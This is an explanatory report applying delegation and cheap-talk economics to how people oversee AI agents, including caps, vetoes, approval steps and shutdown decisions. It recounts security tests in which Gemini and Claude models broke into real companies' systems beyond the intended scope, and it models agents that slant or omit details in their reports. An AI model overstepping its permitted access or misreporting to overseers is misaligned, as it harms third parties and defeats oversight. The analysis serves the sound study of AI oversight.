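# Delegation versus communication between humans and AI systems with uncertain objectives

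## The choice: let the system decide, or ask it and decide yourself

The person responsible for a decision often knows less about it than whoever is doing the work. That person can let the better informed party decide, which is delegation, or ask them for a report and then decide, which is communication. Firms and governments have long faced this choice, and it now arises with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The people who run an agent cannot follow every step, and the agent may come across a fact that bears on whether the task should continue.

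That happened in May 2026, when Google's model Gemini took part in a hacking exercise run by Irregular, a firm that tests AI systems for security capabilities. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the model's task was to retrieve information from a fictional company's software. The company shared its name with a real one, and the model had internet access by mistake. Gemini broke into the systems of three real companies, once by guessing passwords and twice with credentials it found in a public repository. *Another 'rogue' AI incident?* (Jha), citing Reuters, reports Google's account that Gemini took the sites to be within the scope of the test and stopped in all three cases. An Irregular spokesperson said the labs concerned learned of it in late July, about two months later.

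So for a while, as far as anyone has reported, the evidence that the targets were real was available to the model but not to the people who would have wanted the run to end. It is good that Gemini stopped, but nobody should have counted on it. Anthropic found similar incidents when it reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Anthropic Finds Claude Breached Real Companies During Security Evaluations* (Paganini, 2026) reported that the three Claude models involved each behaved differently once there was evidence that the targets were real.

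### Three arrangements for the same run

Suppose that in another run of this kind, the system again finds signs that its target is a live business. The *overseer*, whom economists call the principal, is the party whose interests count and who starts with the right to decide. Here that is the lab, or the engineer acting for it. The *agent* is the better informed party, here the AI system. Its *private information* is whatever it has seen that the overseer has not.

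One option is for the agent to report and the overseer to decide. The agent pauses and sends a message that the server seems to belong to a real company, and a person decides whether the run continues. A *report* here means what economists call cheap talk. The agent gives up nothing by sending it, it binds nobody, and the overseer cannot verify it. Some of what an AI system hands over is not cheap talk, because the overseer can check it by rerunning code or looking up a cited document. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026), which treats the human as principal and the AI system as agent, ranks such verifiable disclosure as more trustworthy than cheap talk. It also argues that ordinary unstructured exchanges, in which the human asks for few sources and checks little, carry the risks of cheap talk. An engineer who reads a one-page summary of an overnight run faces much the same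 risks.

An overseer who relies on the agent's reports can lose information. An agent that would rather keep going can leave out an awkward detail or describe it as minor. An overseer who suspects this will discount what the agent writes, including the parts that are true.

The overseer can instead let the agent decide what to do, including whether to stop itself. This is *delegation* in the strict sense that the agent makes the decision and the overseer does not revise it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, use the word in the same way, for a case in which the agent picks its preferred project and the principal cannot overrule the choice. Delegation loses no information in transmission, because the party that has the information acts on it. The risk is a loss of control, since the agent may do something the overseer would not have done with the same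 facts. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof (2026), in *Leveraging private information when interests diverge*, describe a manager's basic problem as a trade-off between loss of control and loss of information.

Delegation can also be partial. Under *limited discretion*, the overseer fixes a set of permitted actions in advance and the agent chooses freely among them. Spending caps, time limits and lists of forbidden commands all work this way. A sealed test environment is an especially clear example, because the agent may attack anything it can reach and its makers choose what it can reach. Irregular's exercise was meant to have such a limit, but the network was open, so the overseers gave the agent far more discretion than they believed they had.

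*The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022) defines a veto arrangement as one in which the principal (here, the overseer) can only accept the agent's proposal or reject it for an outside option. Under this arrangement, our hypothetical agent would ask before logging in with credentials it had found, or would propose ending the run and wait for a reply. The overseer judges a specific proposal during the run, after the agent has found something and before it acts, whereas limited discretion requires her judgement before the run begins, when nobody knows what the agent will find. A veto is also narrower than the right to decide after a report, because an overseer who says no gets the outside option and cannot write her own plan. The result therefore depends a good deal on what the outside option is, and on whether an unanswered proposal goes ahead or lapses.

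Reviewing an agent's proposals takes attention and time. If a person had spent one minute on one proposal from each of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic examined, the review would have taken about 2,350 hours, more than a working year for one employee. Long tasks generate many proposals per run, so they would take longer to review. The agent also has to wait for each decision, and the situation may change in the meantime.

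Overseers who are short of time tend to approve what they have not examined, and Aghion and Tirole built a model around this. They separate formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the effective control over decisions. Let *E* be the probability that the overseer has learned enough to judge for herself, and *e* the probability that the agent has found something to propose. Her favourite project is worth *B* to her, and the agent's favourite is worth *αB* on average, where *α* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree. If she keeps the right to overrule, she can expect

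*E* · *B* + (1 − *E*) · *e* · *α* · *B*,

less the cost of whatever study she does. The first term covers the cases in which she knows enough to pick her own favourite. The second covers those in which she knows too little and signs the agent's proposal, for fear of choosing something worse. Suppose that *E* is 0.2, *e* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.6. The agent's unexamined proposal then settles 72 per cent of cases, although the overseer could have refused every one of them, and about two thirds of her expected gain comes from projects she did not check. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that move real authority to the subordinate, and their examples include members of a thesis jury who become involved only when the documents arrive and by then have little choice but to accept.

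Signing is sensible in that model because the model assumes that the agent's favourite project always leaves the overseer better off than doing nothing. That assumption may not hold for an AI system with uncertain objectives. An overseer who cannot rule out that the proposal is harmful lacks this reason to sign, but may still sign because the queue is long. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies the distinction between formal and real authority to AI systems that advise managers. It adds that a system that lists the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep formal sign-off. An approval step in a company's procedures is therefore weak evidence about who is deciding.

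The economic study of this choice has two origins. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (2025), an annotated reading list, traces the study of delegation to Bengt Holmström, who asked in his doctoral thesis of the late 1970s and a 1984 paper which actions a principal should leave open to an agent who knows more and has its own interests. The study of communication goes back to *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), in which Crawford and Sobel asked how much a better-informed sender will reveal to a receiver whose decision affects them both. Dessein later compared the two arrangements directly in *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002).

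### What the comparison assumes about the two parties

If the agent and the overseer wanted exactly the same thing, and both knew it, the choice of arrangement would hardly matter apart from the effort of sending messages. It matters because of *bias*, written *b*, which is the gap between what the agent wants and what the overseer would want with the same information. Suppose the decision is how much longer to let a task run. If the overseer, knowing the facts, would choose three more hours and the agent would choose five, then *b* is two hours. Bias here is different from prejudice and from error, because a biased agent still prefers the later hour when it reads the evidence correctly. Saying that an AI system "wants" five hours means only that it would choose five if it could decide. Whether a trained system has wants stable enough for one number to describe them is a separate, contested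 question.

Each side also has to anticipate the other. An *equilibrium* is a pair of strategies, one for each party, in which neither party can gain by changing only its own. Suppose the overseer believes every report and the agent always reports truthfully. With a bias of two hours, this is not an equilibrium, because the agent could distort its report slightly, keep the overseer's trust and get its longer run. Economists look for equilibria to learn how useful reports are once both sides have adjusted to each other. That much adjustment is a lot to expect of a person who has worked with a new system for only a week.

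*Commitment* is the overseer's ability to fix a rule in advance and keep to it after hearing from the agent. In *Optimal delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2008), the principal commits to a set of decisions and the agent then picks its favourite from the set. She must accept that choice even when it reveals something that makes her wish she had drawn the set differently. If she overrides it, the choice was only a report, and an agent that expects her to do this will choose with that in mind. Commitment is awkward in practice for AI systems. The overseer can usually stop a software agent whenever she likes, so a promise never to interfere is hard to believe. But an agent that finishes its work before anyone looks has in effect made the decision itself, whatever the overseer promised.

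The remaining term, *common knowledge*, means something both sides know, know that the other knows, and so on without end. Suppose both know that the agent favours runs two hours too long, but the agent doesn't know that the overseer has found out. The agent will write its reports for a trusting reader, the overseer will correct for the bias, and an analysis that treats *b* as common knowledge will mispredict both. Much of the economic work assumes that the bias is common knowledge. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof include this condition, a "commonly known" bias, when they summarise Dessein's comparison of delegation with communication.

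### Two kinds of uncertainty about objectives

"Uncertain objectives" can mean that the human doesn't know the system's objectives or that the system doesn't know the human's, and the two cases have little in common. Both also differ from ignorance of the facts. According to Google, Gemini attacked three real companies because it mistook them for part of the test. If so, its mistake was about the facts, and a system whose aims everyone fully understood could have made it too.

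The overseer may not know what the agent wants. If she cannot tell whether *b* is two hours, zero, or minus one (an agent that gives up too early), she does not know how to correct its report or how risky it is to delegate. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof study a mild form of this problem. In their game, a manager and a worker prefer the same project in three of four possible situations and disagree in the fourth, and only the worker sees which situation they are in. The manager does not know whether they disagree, but she knows what the worker would want in each situation and how likely each one is.

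The overseer of an AI system may have to decide whether to delegate to it without being sure of its abilities or values. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), the principal bases this decision on her beliefs about three things: how accurate the agent's own beliefs are, how close its values are to hers, and how much it can do that she cannot. Those beliefs can be wrong as well as vague. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can hand a choice to a generative AI system to save the effort of studying it. If she misjudges how closely the system's choices match her own, the mistake distorts her decision about whether to delegate.

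In the other case, the agent does not know what the overseer wants. Standard economic models leave this out, because their agent knows exactly which decision the overseer would prefer but prefers a different one. An AI agent works from a written instruction, which may not cover the situation, and from what it learned about people in training. For example, an order to retrieve a file from a supposedly fictional company's server does not specify what to do if the company turns out to be real. The off-switch game, an AI research model in which a machine chooses whether to let a human switch it off, starts from this kind of uncertainty.

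Crossing the two gives four situations.

| | The agent knows what the overseer wants | The agent does not know what the overseer wants |
|---|---|---|
| **The overseer knows what the agent wants** | The standard models of reports and delegation | The off-switch game, where the machine is known to be trying to serve the human |
| **The overseer does not know what the agent wants** | Models in which the agent's bias is partly or wholly hidden | Probably the position of most people who run AI agents today |

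The case in the bottom right corner is difficult because two explanations fit the same behaviour. For example, an engineer reads in a log that an agent kept running for an hour after the evidence favoured stopping. The agent may have preferred to finish, or it may have thought she would want it to. A clearer instruction will help if the agent misjudged her wishes. But if it knew them and preferred to finish anyway, a clearer instruction won't protect her, and she needs a tighter limit on what the agent can do or a way to find out what it is trying to achieve.

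## Reports and delegation when the agent's bias is known

Suppose an overseer must decide how much longer an AI agent should work on a task. The best length for her depends on facts that only the agent has seen. She knows that it is between zero and ten hours and considers every length in that range equally likely. Both know that the agent would always choose two hours more than is best for her.

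Much of the economic literature starts from a model in which the *state*, θ, is the overseer's ideal action and is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For an action *y*, the overseer loses (*y* − θ)² and the agent loses (*y* − θ − *b*)². The agent's ideal action is therefore θ + *b*, where *b* is its bias. If ten hours count as 1, a bias of two hours makes *b* equal to 0.2. Because errors are squared, missing by two hours is four times as bad as missing by one. *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* (Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, 2009) uses exactly these assumptions, which are a special case of Crawford and Sobel's.

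### Why only vague reports are credible

An overseer who believes every report gives the agent a reason to exaggerate, and correcting for the bias does not help. If she subtracts two hours from every report, an agent that wants five hours will report seven. The agent gains by distorting a precise report however she interprets it, so she has no reason to rely on one.

Vague reports can be credible because they remove the option of exaggerating a little. An agent that can only say "short" or "long" may have to choose between an action slightly below its ideal and one far above it, and it will then prefer the first. Crawford and Sobel showed that in every equilibrium, the agent divides the range of states into intervals and reports, in effect, only which interval the state is in. Kono and Kandori (2021) found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct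 version, so the theorem still holds.

The agent's choice at the boundaries determines how long the intervals are. Call the boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂ and so on up to 1. When the overseer hears that the state lies between two neighbouring boundaries, her best action is the midpoint. An agent that sees a state exactly on the boundary tᵢ has the ideal action tᵢ + *b*. It must be indifferent between the two neighbouring reports, since otherwise agents just to one side of the boundary would switch. Its ideal must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

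tᵢ + *b* = ½ · [(tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2].

Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

(tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4*b*.

Each interval is 4*b* longer than the one before it. The agent always prefers a higher action than the principal does, so the higher report has to lead to an action high enough to discourage exaggeration. That action is the midpoint of the higher interval, so the interval has to be long.

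This limits how many intervals fit between 0 and 1. If the first has length *L*, then *N* intervals have a total length of *NL* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must equal 1. Since *L* must be positive, the largest possible *N* is the largest whole number for which 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1.

The following figures are our own calculations from these formulas. With a bias of half an hour (*b* = 0.05), three intervals fit, with boundaries at 0.133 and 0.467. The agent can credibly say that the task needs less than 1 hour 20 minutes, between that and 4 hours 40 minutes, or more than 4 hours 40 minutes. The overseer then allows 40 minutes, 3 hours or 7 hours 20 minutes, respectively. With a two-hour bias, only two intervals fit, divided at one hour. Nine times out of ten the agent says "more than an hour", and the overseer allows five and a half hours. From *b* = 0.25, a bias of two and a half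 hours, only one interval fits and the agent's report conveys no information. At every bias below that, the agent is most informative when it reports that little time is needed, because that is the report it has least reason to make falsely.

The overseer's expected loss follows from the lengths. A state spread evenly over an interval of length *l* has variance *l*²/12, and the state falls in that interval with probability *l*, so each interval adds *l*³/12 to the loss. The lengths are spaced 4*b* apart around an average of 1/*N*, and the sum works out at

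1/(12*N*²) + *b*²(*N*² − 1)/3.

The first term is what she would lose with *N* equal intervals, and the second is the extra cost of their being unequal.

These figures describe the best case for reports. When an equilibrium with three intervals exists, so does one with two, and one in which the agent's reports carry no information and the overseer is right to ignore them. At *b* = 0.05, her expected losses in the three equilibria are 0.0159, 0.0233 and 0.0833. Economists usually compare other arrangements with the most informative equilibrium. This comparison favors reports, because the model does not guarantee that two parties who are new to each other will reach that equilibrium.

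The agent also suffers from being distrusted. Goltsman and colleagues use an identity from Crawford and Sobel's paper to show that the agent's expected loss under reports equals the overseer's plus *b*². At *b* = 0.2, the agent's expected loss is 0.1008. If the agent could commit to telling her everything, it would lose only 0.04 and she would lose nothing. Both would therefore gain if the agent could not control what she sees, for example if a log that it cannot edit recorded the relevant facts.

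Longer or mediated conversations add little when the agent's bias is small. Goltsman and colleagues allow several rounds of talk and a neutral mediator who hears the agent and makes a recommendation that the overseer may ignore. The best mediator adds random noise, which makes the agent's incentive to exaggerate easier to manage. This mediator can convey some information at biases up to 0.5, beyond the point where a single report becomes useless. At small biases, Kolotilin, Li and Li (2013), in *Optimal Limited Authority for Principal*, put the overseer's loss at roughly *b*/3 with or without the noise.

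### What it costs to let the agent decide

Under full delegation the agent chooses θ + *b* in every state, so the action is wrong by *b* and the overseer loses *b*².

She can do better by permitting only actions up to some cap *c*. The agent then takes its ideal action unless the state is above *c* − *b*, in which case it takes *c*. When the agent is at the cap, she learns only that the state lies between *c* − *b* and 1, so her own best action is the midpoint. The best cap equals that midpoint, so *c* = (*c* − *b* + 1)/2, which gives *c* = 1 − *b*.

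With this cap, the agent is free in states below 1 − 2*b*, and the overseer loses *b*² there. In the remaining states she gets an action in the middle of an interval of length 2*b*, which adds (2*b*)³/12. The total is

(1 − 2*b*)*b*² + 2*b*³/3 = *b*² − 4*b*³/3.

In the example with the two-hour bias, the agent may choose any length up to eight hours. The cap changes the agent's choice only when the right length is above six hours.

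The losses in the table are this report's own calculations from the formulas above. An overseer who decides without information chooses 0.5 and loses 1/12, or 0.0833.

| Bias *b* | In the ten-hour example | Best reports | Full delegation | Any action up to 1 − *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6 minutes | 0.0033 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 30 minutes | 0.0159 | 0.0025 | 0.0023 |
| 0.2 | 2 hours | 0.0608 | 0.0400 | 0.0293 |
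| 0.3 | 3 hours | 0.0833 | 0.0900 | 0.0540 |

The square root of each loss gives a typical error in hours. At a two-hour bias, the typical error is 2.9 hours with no information, about 2.5 hours with reports, exactly 2 hours with full delegation and about 1.7 hours with the cap. Reports therefore help only a little at this bias.

Reports do worst relative to delegation when the bias is small, even though that is also when they are most informative. An agent that nearly agrees with the overseer does little harm when it decides, but even a small bias rules out precise reports. At *b* = 0.01, the overseer's loss from reports is about 33 times its loss from delegation. Shrinking the bias by a factor of ten cuts the loss from delegation by a factor of a hundred, but cuts the loss from reports by a factor of only about ten.

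### Dessein's result, and what he found about vetoes and go-betweens

Dessein showed that an overseer prefers delegation to communication as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to her uncertainty. In the uniform model, as Kolotilin and colleagues restate, full delegation beats every informative equilibrium in reports. This follows from the loss formula. If reports carry any information, *N* is at least 2, so (*N*² − 1)/3 is at least 1 and the second term is at least *b*², the loss under full delegation. The first term is positive, so the total loss from reports is larger.

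The overseer should therefore keep the decision only when reports are useless and the agent's bias is so large that she does better by guessing. That happens when *b*² exceeds 1/12, or *b* exceeds about 0.289, which is the standard deviation of θ. In this model, she should choose full delegation over reports whenever the agent's bias is smaller than her uncertainty about θ, measured by that standard deviation.

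Whether to delegate depends on how the agent's bias compares with the overseer's uncertainty. Suppose the agent still has a two-hour bias, but the overseer already knows that the right length is between four and six hours. If she picks five hours without asking, her typical error (one standard deviation) is about 35 minutes, whereas the agent's choice would be wrong by two hours. The same agent may therefore deserve discretion on an unfamiliar task but not on a routine one.

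Dessein also found that keeping a veto, such as an approval step, typically makes the overseer worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict of interest is extreme. In the example, suppose that refusing a proposal stops the task at once. If the agent always proposed its true ideal, a proposal of three hours would reveal that the right length was one hour, and the overseer would refuse, because zero is closer to one than three is. She would refuse every proposal below four hours. But the veto would then bring back the exaggeration that delegation had removed, because an agent whose ideal is three and a half hours would propose four to avoid being stopped. The overseer could no longer infer from a proposal of four hours that the right length was two, so she would have to distrust that proposal too.

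Dessein also finds that the overseer can benefit from handing the decision to an intermediary whose preferences lie between hers and the agent's, and who decides after hearing the agent's report. He describes the benefit as limiting the loss of control while preserving enough communication. In this model the gain is small (again calculated for this report, using the formulas above). Suppose the agent's bias is *b* = 0.2 and the intermediary's is 0.15. The agent's bias relative to the intermediary is then only 0.05, so reporting adds a loss of 0.0159 to the 0.0225 from the intermediary's own bias. The total is 0.0384, against 0.04 for full delegation and 0.0293 for the cap. The gain disappears when the agent's bias is small, and at *b* = 0.05 no intermediary does better than letting the agent decide. An intermediary is therefore mainly of interest to an overseer who cannot enforce a cap.

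### Why a fixed set of actions can always match reports

The advantage of full delegation over reports depends on the details of the model. An overseer who can make binding commitments has a more robust option, which is to let the agent choose from a suitable set of actions.

In the report equilibrium at *b* = 0.05, the agent's three possible reports lead to the actions 0.067, 0.3 and 0.733. The reports have no other effect, so by choosing a report, the agent chooses one of these actions. If the overseer instead skips the report and lets the agent pick directly from the same three actions, it makes the same choice in every state, and her loss is still 0.0159. She can reduce the loss to 0.0023 by permitting all actions up to 0.95.

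The argument does not depend on the uniform distribution or the squared loss. For any report equilibrium of this kind, some set of permitted actions reproduces it, so limited discretion with the best set is never worse than relying on reports. Goltsman and colleagues make the more general point that binding arbitration can replicate anything that mediation or negotiation achieves. They also prove that no rule beats the simple cap in the uniform model, even if the rule can respond to the agent's report with a lottery. Foerster and Habermacher (2025), in *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, add payments between the two sides and let the agent propose the terms. In the uniform model with squared losses, they find that the principal never keeps the decision once the parties can agree on a set of permitted actions.

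An interval of permitted actions is convenient because the overseer only has to announce a limit. Bengt Holmström proved that an interval is optimal in the uniform model, and later papers relaxed his assumptions. Melumad and Shibano let the bias change with the state. They found that an interval remains best if the bias is not very sensitive to the state, but that the overseer should permit only two actions if it is sufficiently sensitive. Alonso and Matouschek characterised the best set of permitted actions for squared losses in general, and gave conditions for it to be an interval. These conditions hold when the agent's preferences are sufficiently aligned with the overseer's.

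For a constant bias *b*, *Benefiting from Bias* (Ball and Gao, 2023) gives a sufficient condition that is easy to check: *f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) > −1/*b* for every θ, where *f* is the probability density of the state. The condition holds when the density does not fall too steeply, and a smaller bias allows a steeper fall.

The slope affects whether the overseer gains by removing a stretch of actions from the middle of the interval. If the agent's ideal action lies in the lower half of the gap, the agent moves down to the bottom edge, which tends to help her because the agent was aiming too high. If it lies in the upper half, the agent moves up to the top edge, which hurts her. When the two cases are equally likely, the shifts cancel on average but leave her with extra variability, so the gap makes her worse off. When the lower states are much more common, the gap can benefit her.

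*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2009) shows that with finitely many states, the best sets of permitted actions have a different structure from Holmström's, but approach it as the number of states grows. A limit on running time or spending is close to the continuous case, but a list of permitted commands is not, so allowing everything up to some level of severity may not be the best rule for such a list.

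All this requires the overseer to commit to accepting the agent's choice, because whenever that choice is below the cap, she would prefer to reduce it by *b*. She would not want to change a choice at the cap, since 1 − *b* is what she would choose herself on learning that the agent had reached it.

Kolotilin and colleagues study an overseer with less power to commit. She can rule out actions in advance, but she cannot promise to take whichever remaining action the agent recommends. In their example, a university commits to either promoting or dismissing a tenure candidate, but does not promise to accept the department's recommendation. They also mention firms that configure business software to make some decisions unavailable.

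Even this weaker power helps considerably. With a two-hour bias, the best such menu has only two entries, 2.9 hours and 7.1 hours (the figures for this menu are this report's own calculations). The agent recommends the longer run whenever the right length is above three hours. The overseer would then prefer 6.5 hours, but 7.1 is the closest option, so she follows the recommendation without having promised to. Her expected loss is 0.0392, compared with 0.0608 under ordinary reports and 0.04 under full delegation. Kolotilin and colleagues find that the restricted menu beats full delegation at biases above roughly 0.197. At very small biases full delegation does better, though the menu's loss, about 4*b*²/3, is still far below the *b*/3 loss from ordinary reports.

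This arrangement probably suits software agents better than a promise not to interfere does, because the overseer may be able to run a program only for lengths of time that the system offers.

### When the agent still has to find out the facts

So far we have assumed that the agent knows the state from the start. Often it has to investigate first, by reading files or running tests, and how much effort it puts in may depend on who will decide.

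In Aghion and Tirole's model, delegation gives the agent more reason to search for its favourite project. Let *v* be the agent's benefit from that project, *βv* its average benefit from the overseer's favourite, and *E*, as before, the probability that the overseer has learned enough to judge for herself. If she can overrule the agent, its search matters only when she is uninformed, so finding its favourite is worth (1 − *E*)*v* on average. If the agent decides, finding its favourite gains it *v* when she is uninformed and (1 − *β*)*v* when she is informed, since it would otherwise have followed her suggestion. The average gain is then (1 − *βE*)*v*. With *E* at 0.8 and *β* at 0.6, finding its favourite is worth 0.2*v* to the agent if the overseer can overrule it and 0.52*v* if the agent decides, so a well-informed overseer who keeps the right to overrule cuts the agent's reason to search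 by more than half.

Aghion and Tirole conclude that some overload can be useful, because a busy overseer intervenes less and her subordinates show more initiative. It is unclear how far this applies to AI systems. The effect would carry over only if a system searches less thoroughly when it expects to be overruled, which depends on the particular system.

The need to search also changes which actions the overseer should permit. In Ball and Gao's model, the agent must exert effort for a chance to learn the state. If the bias is small enough, the best set of permitted actions has a cap and a gap around the action that an uninformed agent would choose. With a half-hour bias, an uninformed agent would pick five and a half hours. Forbidding lengths close to that leaves the agent worse off if it stays uninformed, which gives it more reason to search. Ball and Gao also find that, for a range of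 effort cost functions, the overseer prefers an agent with a small bias to one with none, because the bias lets her design a set that penalizes an uninformed agent while hurting her less.

Reports can be strictly better than delegation when the agent chooses what to learn about. In *Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019), the overseer and the agent each have their own ideal action, and the two are positively correlated. Both agree on the status quo until new information arrives, so the agent has no constant bias in one direction. The agent can study either ideal action as precisely as it likes, at no cost. The overseer sees what the agent studies but not what it finds.

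An expert that will make the decision studies only its own ideal action and then takes it. If the expert must instead report to an overseer, the overseer will discount advice based on that research. If the discount is severe enough, the expert does better to learn the overseer's ideal action perfectly and stay partly ignorant of its own. Its advice is then equally useful to both, and the overseer can follow it.

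When the expert chooses its research so that both sides agree on what to do with it, the overseer loses half as much as under delegation. Suppose each side's ideal action has variance σ² and the correlation between them is *ρ*. Under delegation, the overseer loses the average squared distance between the two ideals, which is 2(1 − *ρ*)σ². When the expert chooses its research this way, she loses (1 − *ρ*)σ² (calculated here from the model's assumptions). At a correlation of 0.8, her loss falls from 0.4σ² to 0.2σ².

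Deimen and Szalay give two conditions for this. Extreme disagreement between the two sides must be likely enough that biased advice would have little effect, and the overseer must be able to observe the expert's research. If the expert could study its own interests in secret, it would, and communication would perform badly. Their example is an in-house consultant whose file requests the firm can monitor. A complete record of the files an AI agent opened could serve a similar purpose if it shows what the agent was trying to learn.

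The replication argument does not cover this case, because it takes the agent's knowledge as given. The reports here could lead to any action, so the matching set would permit every action. Under such full delegation, the expert would go back to studying its own ideal. The overseer's freedom to ignore the advice directed the research, and the overseer gives up that freedom by committing to a fixed set of permitted actions.

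### The assumptions behind these results

The formulas depend on several assumptions, and some are much harder to meet with an AI system than others.

- Both sides know *b*. The interval boundaries, the cap at 1 − *b* and the two-entry menu all depend on its exact value, so an overseer who is unsure of the agent's bias cannot calculate any of them.
- The bias is the same in every state and always points the same way. An agent that runs easy tasks too long and abandons hard ones too early does not fit.
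- The agent knows the state and knows what the overseer would want in it. In the basic model it also learns this for free.
- The state is uniform and losses are squared. Kolotilin and colleagues vary the second assumption by letting the loss be the error raised to a power above 1. Full delegation produces the same error every time, while their restricted menu produces errors that vary, so the menu does better when the power is close to 1 and full delegation does better when large errors are especially costly.
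- The action can take any value along a line. A decision with only two options, such as whether to shut a system down, needs separate treatment.
- The overseer can commit herself to full delegation or to a cap.
- The two sides deal with each other once, without payments or penalties, and she cannot check the report. An overseer who can audit some reports and restrict an agent that she catches misleading her is in a better position than the one in this model.

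## A yes-or-no decision such as shutdown

An overseer who sets the length of a task can choose a shorter one than the agent requests. She can't make this kind of partial adjustment when the only decision is whether to shut the task down now. Delegation therefore loses most of the advantage it has over reports when the action can take any value in a range.

*Accept or Reject?* (Garfagnini, Ottaviani and Norman Sørensen, 2014) compares delegation with communication for a principal who must approve or refuse a project, such as a mortgage application or a paper submitted to a journal. We read "accept" as letting the task continue and "reject" as shutting it down, though this is our interpretation and parts of it fit poorly.

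In the model, the task is either good or bad. Stopping it gives both sides zero. If a bad task continues, each side loses *R*_B. If a good task continues, the overseer gets *R*_G and the agent gets *R*_G + *b*, so the agent's bias *b* applies only to good tasks. Both sides initially believe that the task is good with probability *p*. The agent then sees a signal *s* between 0 and 1. In the version used here, the signal has density 2*s* if the task is good and 2(1 − *s*) if it is bad, so high signals favour continuing.

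Each side would like to continue whenever the signal is above a cutoff. For the agent, the cutoff is *T*/(1 + *T*), where

*T* = [(1 − *p*)/*p*] · *R*_B/(*R*_G + *b*),

and setting *b* to zero gives the overseer's.

Suppose that *p* is 0.4 and that *R*_G and *R*_B are both 1. (The figures for this example, and for its variations below, are our own calculations.) If the overseer could see the agent's signal, she would continue above 0.6. When the actual cutoff is *t*, her expected value is

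0.4(1 − *t*²) − 0.6(1 − *t*)² = 0.16 − (*t* − 0.6)².

Her own cutoff is therefore worth 0.16 to her, while shutting down every task is worth zero. An agent with a bias of 0.5 continues above 0.5, so delegating to it is worth 0.15.

### When the overseer knows only what the agent tells her

Suppose that the agent recommends and the overseer decides. The agent recommends continuing whenever its signal is above 0.5, as it would if it made the decision itself. Some of those recommendations rest on signals between 0.5 and 0.6, where the overseer would rather stop, but she cannot tell which ones. Two thirds of the tasks that the agent recommends are good, so she follows every recommendation, and the outcome is the same as under delegation.

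This continues up to a bias of 5, where the agent's cutoff has fallen to 0.2 and exactly half of the recommended tasks are good. Above that, the overseer does better to ignore the agent and shut the task down. At a bias of 12.5, the agent would continue on any signal above 0.1, so delegation is worth −0.09 and keeping the decision is worth zero. Garfagnini and colleagues prove in general that, with an uninformed principal, asking for reports and delegating are equivalent whenever the reports are informative, and asking for reports is strictly better when they are not.

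Dessein's result differs because his overseer can choose any action along a line, which gives the agent a reason to exaggerate slightly, so only vague reports are credible. With two options, the agent needs to convey only which one it prefers, and the overseer cannot respond to "continue" by continuing slightly less. The report loses no information that the agent would have used, but the decision keeps the agent's bias.

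This is discouraging for an approval step, because an overseer who knows only what the agent tells her will either approve every request to continue or refuse them all.

If *p* is at least one half in this example, she would let the task run even without advice, and the agent's reports are informative at every bias. The agent wants to continue more than she does, so she can believe it when it recommends stopping. With *p* at 0.6 and a bias of 12.5, following the agent is worth about 0.235, compared with 0.2 for always continuing. People usually start a long task because they expect it to be worth finishing, so a *p* of at least one half may be the more common case.

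The equivalence also assumes that the two sides settle on the informative equilibrium. Garfagnini and colleagues set the uninformative equilibrium aside as unnatural. *Optimally Biased Expertise* (2022), where the agent must first acquire its information, treats that equilibrium as a practical risk of relying on reports. Delegation avoids this risk in that model because it has only one equilibrium. In our example, the overseer loses the whole 0.15 if the two sides settle on the uninformative equilibrium.

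### When the overseer has information of her own

An engineer may know things that the agent doesn't, such as which customers depend on a server. Garfagnini and colleagues model this by giving the principal, here the engineer, her own signal. It is as accurate as the agent's signal, and the two are independent given the state of the task.

In the example with a bias of 0.5, the agent now recommends continuing when its signal is above 0.354. Whatever the agent recommends, the overseer shuts the task down if her own signal is below 0.417 and continues if it is above 0.875. Between those values, she follows the agent's recommendation. The agent's cutoff is lower than before because its recommendation now matters only when her signal is in this middle range, and in this example such a signal is moderately good news about the task.

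| Arrangement, with a bias of 0.5 | Value to the overseer |
|---|---|
| The agent decides | 0.150 |
| The overseer decides on her own signal alone | 0.160 |
| The task continues only if both vote for it | 0.199 |
| The agent recommends continuing or stopping, and she decides | 0.210 |
| The agent picks one of three grades, and she decides | 0.215 |

Garfagnini and colleagues also consider an overseer who checks her own signal first and hands the decision over only if it is inconclusive. This gives the same 0.210 as a two-way recommendation. If the recommendation can also take a third value, roughly "unsure", reporting does better than handing the decision over, because she can combine the report with what she knows.

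Voting does worse because the agent votes to continue on signals as low as 0.268. It does so because its vote matters whenever the overseer votes to continue, including when her own signal is very favourable. The overseer also cannot continue over the agent's objection, even when her own evidence is strong.

The overseer can do slightly better still by promising to give her own signal less weight. Garfagnini and colleagues work an example that corresponds to even odds, equal gains and losses, and a bias of 0.8. Without a promise, she decides on her own authority to stop below 0.375 and to continue above 0.875. The best promise lowers those thresholds to about 0.29 and 0.75, and the agent responds by raising its cutoff from 0.25 to 0.339. By our calculation, this raises her value only from 0.297 to 0.303, so she loses little if nobody would believe the promise.

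### What it costs to ask

The analysis so far has ignored the demand on the overseer's attention. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models an AI system that can act or ask. In this model, the human incurs a penalty, here called *k*, for every query, whether she then trusts the system or steps in.

If the overseer is uninformed and has nothing to add to the agent's recommendation, asking her is worth 0.15 − *k* and delegating is worth 0.15, so delegating is better for any *k* > 0. The same is true in this example whenever delegating has positive value. When it has negative value, she should shut the task down without reading the report, because the report is uninformative.

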